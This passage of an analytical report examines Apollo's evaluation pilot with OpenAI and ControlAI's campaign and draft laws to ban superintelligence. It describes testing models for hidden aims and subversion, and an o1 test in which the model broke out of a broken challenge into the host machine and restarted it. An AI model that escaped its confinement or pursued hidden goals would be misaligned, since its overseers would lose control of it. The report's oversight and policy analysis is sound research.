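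Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining three questions. Both will cover its methods, its conclusions and what it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the employee said.

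These terms are better than what outside testers had before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) describes OpenAI's earlier practice. Evaluators could publish freely about a released model, but their pre-release work was confidential or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI had the final say on which parts of their reports went into its system cards.

OpenAI chose three other assessors. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

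Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so readers can compare both agreements with the open letter.

| | Open letter | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess risk | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may remove | Only material that would harm a few listed interests, and only for a limited time | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
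| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Apollo's general policy is to charge the market rate | None from OpenAI, which covers computing and office costs |

Transluce's terms are weaker on publication but stronger on money. It can also take a dispute directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report.

Goodfire's role is less like an audit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in late November, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that it looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if a client might one day buy its assessor, the assessor has a conflict of interest that none of Apollo's rules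 on fees would cover.

### The dispute over access

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up and the assessors were credible, but judged that it fell short of Altman's September pledge. Transluce's own announcement supports that judgment by describing its access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under an agreement with the White House, which Mowshowitz thought plausible, but didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge.

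EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo also considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alexander Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive result. OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, computing power and help from staff.

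Both descriptions could be true. OpenAI listed the kinds of material Apollo would see, while Meinke objected to how little of the model's development that material would cover. EconoTimes' account does not make clear whether OpenAI reduced the scope after the announcement or had wanted it narrow from the start.

The scope matters because two of the four claims say that something never happened. A single clear example of subversion would disprove them, but a small sample can't do much to confirm them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 internal tasks, and that Apollo checks 10,000 tasks at random. The chance that it misses every attempt is:

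(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

Apollo would have to check about 300,000 tasks to bring that chance down to 5%. Software could read that many, but the result would depend on whether the software detects subversion. Random sampling wouldn't help with the parts of training that OpenAI keeps out of scope. With the access Meinke described, Apollo could report that it had found subversion or that it couldn't tell, but it would have little basis for reporting that there was none.

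Apollo also needs OpenAI's employees to speak freely, and recent firings may have discouraged them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, who had been on Apollo's starting team. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned OpenAI's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. OpenAI defended its decision by alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who saw the firings will probably be more careful about what they tell six visitors from Apollo.

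Apollo has at least shown that it will criticize a company it depends on. It complained about OpenAI, its most frequent client, less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, and in 2025 it had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Its dependence limits what it can find out more than what it is willing to say, because OpenAI still decides which models and records it sees. Those limits may loosen. After their pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

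## What does ControlAI want, and how does it campaign?

ControlAI wants governments to forbid anyone from building superintelligence. Its campaign depends on lawmakers, and it believes that most of them have never heard of superintelligence. Unlike Apollo, it doesn't need AI companies to give it access to their models.

### The case for a ban

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, puts the case in a few lines, and Andrea Miotti, its founder, has given the reasons at greater length elsewhere. The argument has five steps:

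1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they could succeed before 2030.
2. Nobody has a method for controlling such a system.
3. If anyone builds one anyway, humanity could die out.
4. Companies won't hold back by themselves, because each expects its rivals to go ahead.
5. Governments must therefore forbid superintelligence in every country.

The exact date matters little. In a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti defended a range of 3 to 15 years and argued that governments would find even 15 years a difficult deadline to meet.

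A bigger problem is that ControlAI has no fixed definition of what it wants to ban. Its home page describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which outlines its current campaign, refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. But the campaign's policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would ban any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. An AI that did most office jobs slightly better than people would probably break that rule, yet it wouldn't be more powerful than a nation. In the US, Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has an even lower threshold. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do so.

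Miotti accepts that any legal definition will have edge cases and would leave them to the courts. He also wants governments to give AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers and compare the results. If an AI did better than the workers, regulators would treat it as if it had exceeded a limit on computing power. This test would give regulators something to measure, but it would also set the legal limit near ordinary human ability, far below the AI described on ControlAI's home page.

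The claim that nobody can control a superintelligence may seem odd to people who use today's chatbots, which are mostly helpful. Miotti responded by comparing the usual training method to giving an animal treats when it does something nice and hitting it when it doesn't. The trainer learns little about what the animal has understood, or how it will act somewhere new. Apollo's results partly support him, because Apollo cannot certify that even current models have no hidden aims. The results don't show that control is impossible, or that researchers won't find a method in time.

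The evidence that AI could cause extinction is mainly expert opinion. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) cites a statement signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chance of a catastrophe for civilization was 10% to 25%. These are informed guesses about something that has never happened. Miotti himself goes further, and told the podcast that if everyone rushes ahead, "I believe we will die." But the argument doesn't depend on his being right about that, because a 5% chance of extinction would justify very strict laws. Only people who think the chance is tiny can reject this step.

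Miotti argues that companies can't be relied on to be careful, even though their own staff would die too, because a company that solved the problem of control still couldn't make its competitors use the solution, least of all those in other countries. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written with Miotti, adds a recent example. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models, the highest danger rating in its own rules. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding when a model reaches such a rating.

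The failure of voluntary restraint is a good reason for binding rules, but governments could license superintelligence, as they do nuclear power stations, instead of banning it. ControlAI's reply relies on Miotti's argument in *Taking control* that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they build it. Miotti conceded that AI experts don't know how to show this. If so, a licensing system with an honest safety test would effectively ban superintelligence until somebody learned how to pass. This is the best part of ControlAI's case, because other dangerous industries already have to prove safety first. Someone who expects AI companies to be able to do so soon would still prefer licensing to a ban.

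### One laboratory for the whole world

Miotti's first proposals would have let only one institution build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) described an international laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced systems. Miotti listed Conjecture as his affiliation. Member states would order cloud computing companies to block any training run outside the laboratory that used more than 10^24 operations (basic computer calculations). *Taking control* describes this threshold as about the size of ChatGPT.

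The consortium would begin with models at the level of GPT-4 and try to build safer versions with the same abilities. If it could prove these were safe, it would slowly make them more capable. Otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison. Member states would share the benefits, which the three authors expected to begin with narrow scientific tools, perhaps for curing cancer.

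The paper mentions Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's plan for AI that reasons in ways people can follow, as one possible safer design. It also acknowledges that such designs can't compete with ordinary models that use more computing power, a problem Conjecture also had with its plan. The consortium would solve this by making those competing models illegal.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy and a single site could slow safety research, and that a discovery that made small models safer might also make large ones more powerful if it leaked. They didn't discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

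*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that countries ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and regulate those that use more than 10^21. The countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise these limits, and would have to lower them as researchers found ways to do more with less computing power.

He offered these ideas to the governments preparing for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He proposed that one country adopt a cap first, and that most of the major AI powers sign the treaty within a year of the summit. Governments would also run emergency drills, such as contacting OpenAI and having it withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. The major powers signed no such treaty, and the proposal served mainly as a draft for what came next.

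### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for surviving the development of AI in three phases.

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws and institutions strong enough to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti chose a specific number so that he could ask whether each measure would last that long. He thought 20 years was about right because new institutions take a long time to build, and he knew people who considered it too short.

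Phase 1, "Stability", would create international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing the national laws. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would develop a science of intelligence. Miotti compares the present to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but couldn't measure by how much. With a measure of intelligence, developers could predict what a system would be able to do before building it, and stop short of superintelligence.

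During Phase 0 the law would prohibit four things, which also appear in ControlAI's policy brief:

- **Superintelligent AI.** No system may surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **AI that improves AI.** Miotti wanted to prevent a model like GPT-4 from giving considerable help in developing GPT-5. He would still let a chip designer use AI, or an AI developer use it to transcribe a meeting.
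- **AI that can escape.** No system may be able to break out of the computers its developers confine it to. Miotti pointed to a test in which OpenAI's o1, given a broken hacking challenge, got into the machine that was running the test and started a new copy of the challenge there.
- **Unbounded AI.** Developers must have a sound argument that a system won't use dangerous abilities.

The rule against unbounded AI turns the central aim of Cognitive Emulation into a legal duty. Miotti compared it to bridge building, where engineers know how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone drives across. Some AI already meets this standard. AlphaFold's developers can be confident that it will predict the shapes of proteins and won't start hacking, while developers of general chatbots usually can't be sure what their systems won't do.

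ControlAI insists it opposes only superintelligence, and its proposals leave narrow tools alone. But two of these rules would affect AI companies well before anyone built a superintelligence. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up work on the next ones. If a regulator demanded a sound safety argument for every general model, it might also have to take popular ones off the market.

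### How the limits on computing power would work

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to police because training a large model takes big, expensive data centers that use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. Under ControlAI's brief, developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Data centers and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would also need a license, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third type of license, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

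A limit on the speed of data centers gives inspectors time to act. Miotti compared this to the "breakout time" in nuclear policy, the time a country would need to build a bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. The two limits in the brief show how it works. A data center just below the licensing limit would need this long to train a model that requires a license:

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

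Doing it faster would require smuggling in more chips or linking several data centers, and slow connections between the sites would waste much of their computing power.

But researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, it would fall by a factor of about a million over the 20 years of Phase 0, from 10^25 operations to about 10^19. The same data center could then do the job in about a minute and a half. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers.

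Miotti agrees that computing power is only a stand-in for ability, so the plan also bans particular abilities in models of any size and compares AI with remote workers. Those rules are much harder to enforce than a limit on data centers, because an inspector can't tell from outside a building what a model inside can do. The plan is therefore strongest in its early years, and it would need the better science of Phase 2 well before the 20 years were over.

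The brief is also far less strict about computing power than Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal. The treaty would have banned training above 10^24 operations. Under the brief, a company could use ten times as many without a license, provided the model had none of the forbidden abilities.

### Rival countries and lost benefits

*A Narrow Path* proposes an international commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would monitor large stocks of chips and check that countries enforced the prohibitions. Countries would also monitor each other. In future, special chips might report whether a training run was authorized, which would make checking AI easier than checking nuclear material.

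On whether the US and China would agree to this, Miotti told the podcast that the alternative was war. He said a country that can't persuade a rival to stop building superintelligence will have to force it, and forcing a nuclear power is "quite tricky". He also gave examples of international restraint that had worked, including nuclear inspections, the ban on biological weapons and the rules against human cloning.

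These examples are less encouraging than he suggests. Nuclear treaties have slowed the spread of the bomb, but nine countries have it. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret program to make them. The world survived both failures, but by ControlAI's reasoning it might not survive a single superintelligence, so a ban would have to work better than the agreements it is modeled on. Enforcement could be especially difficult in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and local governments often protect successful companies.

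There is still a case for trying, because if both governments believed that superintelligence would kill their own people, neither would have a reason to build it first, whereas a country can gain from having a secret nuclear weapon. ControlAI's plan therefore depends on convincing the leaders of rival states that its third step is true. A government that thought extinction unlikely and expected superintelligence to bring military dominance would have a strong reason to cheat.

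Smaller countries would need other reasons to join, so the plan offers them GUARD, an international laboratory much like the 2023 consortium. GUARD would do advanced research under strict security and share the results with member states. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked why a country like Nigeria should trust this promise when many discoveries could also serve as weapons. Miotti conceded that the laboratory might have to share some results only with governments.

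Docker also raised the danger of an authoritarian world government. Miotti replied that people already accept a ban on building nuclear weapons in the backyard. He also thought delay would lead to more surveillance, because once dangerous AI had spread to every home, governments would have to watch every home to control it.

Even if everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligence, some people might die of diseases that a superintelligence under human control could have cured decades sooner. Miotti answers that AI will still transform society without superintelligence, and he expected existing trends to automate the vast majority of labor. That expectation is hard to reconcile with strict limits on general systems that outperform remote workers. Under those limits, narrow tools, or general ones that a regulator had approved, would have to do most of that labor.

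### The Compendium

*A Narrow Path* sets out what governments should do. In the same month, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two colleagues published *The Compendium*, which explains why governments should take those steps. All five had worked at Conjecture.

*The Compendium* brings together points that its authors felt had mostly appeared before, but never as one complete account. They planned to keep revising it. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), an interview about the document, covers the motives of AI companies, the effects of AI on jobs and the difference between software that people write and AI that they "grow" by training. *The Compendium* is the clearest sign that ControlAI and Conjecture's leaders shared a worldview as well as some staff.

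### From deepfakes to superintelligence

ControlAI's early campaigns were more varied. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, lists recommendations for the 2023 summit, criticism of the EU's draft AI Act and work on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people).

The dispute over the AI Act concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave these models to codes of conduct, while ControlAI campaigned for binding rules. The final law covers general-purpose models, but *How to Help*, ControlAI's guide for supporters, says there is a gap on superintelligence.

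Deepfakes were already hurting people, so a campaign about them didn't have to persuade anyone that the danger was real. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so lawmakers have to take its danger partly on trust. When ControlAI made superintelligence the main subject of its campaigns, it needed a way to persuade lawmakers despite this.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI launched the Direct Institutional Plan in March 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, a saved copy of a ControlAI page, explains that the group thought other plans dealt with only parts of the problem, and did so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". ControlAI's own method is to write policies that would prevent superintelligence, then explain the danger to everyone with a role in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

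A British member of parliament who has never thought about superintelligence might first hear of it from a constituent who has watched a video about AI and used ControlAI's website to write to her. A ControlAI adviser then emails her to ask for a meeting. At the meeting, the adviser describes the risk of extinction, tells her which scientists and company heads have warned of it, and explains what a law could do.

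ControlAI then asks her to state publicly that AI poses a risk of extinction and that the most powerful systems need binding regulation. If she agrees, ControlAI adds her name to a list on its website, and the adviser can mention her support when approaching her colleagues. Later, ControlAI can show her its draft bill and ask her to argue for it in parliament. Because the government controls most of what parliament votes on, ControlAI also lobbies ministers and officials. If enough countries passed such laws, they could negotiate a treaty.

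In a trial lasting less than three months, more than 20 UK lawmakers gave their public support. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it had briefed, so it had briefed about 60 at most. That is an impressive rate for a small group with an alarming message. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more sympathetic than those who don't, so the rate may fall as ControlAI briefs more of parliament. Signing a statement also carries little risk for a politician. Voting for a law that might drive AI companies abroad would be stronger evidence that the briefing had worked.

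Miotti expects the campaign to get easier as it grows. He wrote on a forum that the staff who began the work with lawmakers had no political connections and at most a few years' experience in policy. New employees get a tested script and a list of supporters to show people, and ControlAI revises its briefing every week based on what happens in meetings. British support also helps in other countries, because lawmakers are more willing to listen if politicians elsewhere already take the subject seriously. Miotti was arguing for a much bigger budget at the time, so he had a reason to be optimistic, but his account explains why ControlAI seeks signatures before it has a majority for any law.

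For the same reason, ControlAI briefs video creators and helps them make educational videos, and it does the same for journalists. Miotti wants the danger to become common knowledge, meaning that people know about it and know that others do too. A politician who worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of sounding foolish. That fear should fade once voters write in about the danger. In the US, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials.

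In the UK, ControlAI is a non-profit company without charitable status, so it can exist to change the law, a political purpose that charities aren't allowed to have. In the US, its 501(c)(4) status frees it from the limits on lobbying that apply to ordinary charities, though American donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes.

Miotti deliberately limits the campaign to superintelligence. When a reader asked whether a successful ban would strengthen people who oppose technology in general, he agreed that it could. He said this would be bad, though better than extinction, and gave it as one reason not to campaign against AI more broadly.

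### Would the ban ever end?

In September 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers had introduced bills to ban superintelligence in both the US and the UK. Two weeks later, TIME published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, in which Miotti (2026) urged governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

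Miotti has become less definite about what should follow a ban. His 2023 treaty proposal would have let an international agency lift the limits once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. *A Narrow Path* aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In his forum comments, Miotti wrote that it was "unclear to us" whether anyone should eventually look for a safe way to build it, and that a worldwide ban would have to come first either way. He also expected that the institutions enforcing the ban would have to keep changing as the technology did.

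## What has ControlAI achieved, and what do its critics say?

ControlAI has not yet persuaded any country to ban superintelligence. In October 2026, no country had a law aimed specifically at superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). ControlAI has won the support of more than 125 UK lawmakers and some parliamentary time, and an MP is willing to introduce a bill it drafted.

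### The signatures

ControlAI started contacting UK lawmakers in December 2024 and signed up more than 20 in its first trial. A year later the total passed 100, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The supporters included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

By 5 May 2026 the total was 125, according to a study on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

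Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI gained about 100 supporters in its first year and at most 25 in the next five months. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, still gave the total as "over 125" after Andy Burnham's government had taken office (Sobel). Miotti has mentioned more than 130, but that figure covers all of ControlAI's campaigns. He had expected each new supporter to make the next one easier to recruit. The most sympathetic lawmakers may have signed first, or ControlAI's staff may have had less time for recruiting once they were working on legislation.

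The statement these lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's own position. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It doesn't ask for a ban, and it mentions extinction only as a warning from experts.

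The 125 signatures therefore don't show how many lawmakers want to prohibit superintelligence. A letter of 11 September 2026 is a better guide. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers used the letter to ask Burnham to support a ban and to seek an international agreement while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

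### How many lawmakers agree after a briefing?

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026. By its own calculation, which excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or just before one began, about 48.5% of the lawmakers it briefed became supporters. Dividing its 125 supporters by 160 meetings gives 78%, which is too high because some of them signed without a meeting.

The two figures fit together. If each of 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker, then:

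160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signed after a briefing

125 − 78 = 47 signed without one

The study estimates that emails from constituents brought in 5 to 10 supporters, which would explain only a small part of the 47.

The best estimate is therefore one supporter for every two lawmakers ControlAI has briefed. It reported more than one in three for its early trial, so the rate hasn't fallen as it has briefed more of Parliament. But both numbers come from ControlAI and cover only lawmakers who agreed to meet it.

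### Is that unusually good?

lgonza and the other author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that sought public commitments, mostly from politicians. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

The two authors weren't independent judges of ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and belong to it, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all this and invited criticism.

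A bigger problem is that the campaigns counted different things. One collected pledges from voters and another from local councillors, while ControlAI's total mixes MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures. MPs are the hardest of these to win over and matter most for passing a law. Four of the campaigns can be compared on MPs alone, using the study's figures and taking half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters as MPs:

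| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge and The Big Ask. The study's explanation, that those two campaigns had an easier job, is reasonable. Before the People's Pledge began, a poll had found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the launch. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. It also asked less of MPs, since the 412 who backed it signed an early day motion, which is little more than a list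 of names. ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that hardly any MP had discussed.

One of the study's percentages is also too high. The study reports that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge on Palestine. But 125 people is 8.9% of about 1,400, roughly the number of MPs and peers, and 32 of the 125 were neither. Without those 32, the share is 6.6%.

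ControlAI has done well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, especially since the study compared it only with well-known and fairly successful campaigns. But the numbers don't show that it recruits faster than those campaigns did. The Big Ask also led to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, three and a half years after its launch. ControlAI's campaign was less than two years old in late 2026, so it still has time to match that.

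### Two debates and an amendment

The House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence in January 2026, both of a kind that ends without a vote. According to the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first by thanking ControlAI for help with his speech. His requests to the government matched ControlAI's aims almost exactly: acknowledge that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and promote a treaty against it.

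Not everyone shared his priorities. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party thought there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI. Baroness Kidron worried more about the state's growing reliance on American companies whose systems it can't inspect or easily replace.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, opened the second debate by asking about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The ten members who spoke before the minister were about evenly divided on the idea (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)). Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones would have welcomed one but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham feared that if Western countries stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first, because it would take fewer resources than a nuclear weapon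 and be easier to hide.

Markham's fear is premature while training a leading model still takes enormous data centers. He objected to a "one-sided" moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and declined to speculate about new laws. Lord Clement-Jones had already criticized that approach, arguing that regulating how people use a system doesn't help once the system is more intelligent than its regulator.

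ControlAI then tried to amend a government bill. On 18 March 2026 MPs proposed NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

NC12 would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale damage to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says passing NC12 could make the UK the first country to define superintelligence in law.

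MPs had not yet considered NC12 in May, so the study's description of it as the first time Parliament had "considered" such powers is too strong. An emergency switch is easier to support than a ban because it leaves AI companies alone until something goes wrong, but it would be useless against a system that had already copied itself to another country.

### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the UK's bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, with helping. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law.

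ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives a definition of superintelligence that the group's other documents lack. It defines superintelligence by the threat it poses instead of comparing it with human intelligence. An AI system counts if it can seriously damage the UK's security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that only did office work better than people would be legal.

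Nobody could safely wait for such a system to exist before acting, so the draft also restricts what might lead to one:

- **Computing power.** The largest suppliers would have to record who uses their AI hardware, how much and for what, and report anyone they suspected of developing superintelligence.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without meaningful human direction.
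- **Automated research.** It would be a crime to work towards AI that does a substantial part of AI research while setting its own goals or methods.

An individual who developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automated research. Inspectors could enter a company's offices and test its models without letting the company watch.

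These rules would affect companies long before anyone built a superintelligence. Under the draft, deliberately improving a model's hacking ability counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. To find and fix security weaknesses, a London laboratory might train a model to break into computer systems on its own. Its managers might then risk life in prison, even though many people would want them to do this work.

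The draft also requires the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries at least twice a year, and rehearse emergency plans every six months. But companies could still legally do work that takes place wholly abroad. Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium is stronger against this draft, because the British ban would begin three months after the bill became law, even if no other country had agreed to one.

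Some of the drafting is careless. For example, the section that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection. Parliament could easily correct such mistakes, and the version Sobel introduced may already differ.

### The government's refusal

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban wasn't the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

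Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later gave an unusual reason, saying that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the electricity and data centers to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told Breese he thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on other people's work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but usually not a criminal charge.

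Narayan's point about data centers is harder to dismiss. If nobody could build superintelligence in the UK anyway, a British ban would have few drawbacks but would also prevent little. It would matter mainly as a first step towards a treaty, which is what ControlAI intends it to be. Burnham plans to use the G20 presidency to promote a global code for AI, which is closer to what ControlAI wants than the government's position in January.

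The bill's second reading, the first occasion for a full debate, was due on 13 November, but the bill probably didn't get a full debate that day. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake was still asking for binding rules and for the government to lead international talks.

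One explanation for the refusal is that ControlAI has concentrated on people who can't make government policy. The Torchbearer study found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers don't necessarily do what the companies they meet want, and they may simply have disagreed with ControlAI. But backbench MPs and peers have few ways to overrule a government with a majority.

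It is also hard to tell how much ControlAI has contributed to the political interest in superintelligence. Breese credits the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon with bringing the subject to wide public attention, and reports that cyberattacks by AI agents on government bodies added to the pressure. ControlAI didn't cause those events, but it had a bill and dozens of willing lawmakers ready when they happened, as it had planned.

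### The United States and Canada

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill later that month, as The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reported.

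The bill would ban AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", according to the summary by Sanders and Casar. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar argued that AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

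ControlAI probably didn't write this bill. It openly takes credit for the British one, the two bills define superintelligence differently, and a pause on all advanced AI goes beyond ControlAI's narrower message. ControlAI may have influenced the bill, since by May 2026 its staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices. As Out-Law points out, the bill conflicts with the policies of the Trump administration and of the Republicans who control Congress, so it is unlikely to pass.

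In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary committees then held several hearings on superintelligence. Miotti testified to the House of Commons ethics committee in March 2026, and Connor Leahy to a Senate committee in April. ControlAI has since begun a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

### Polls and video creators

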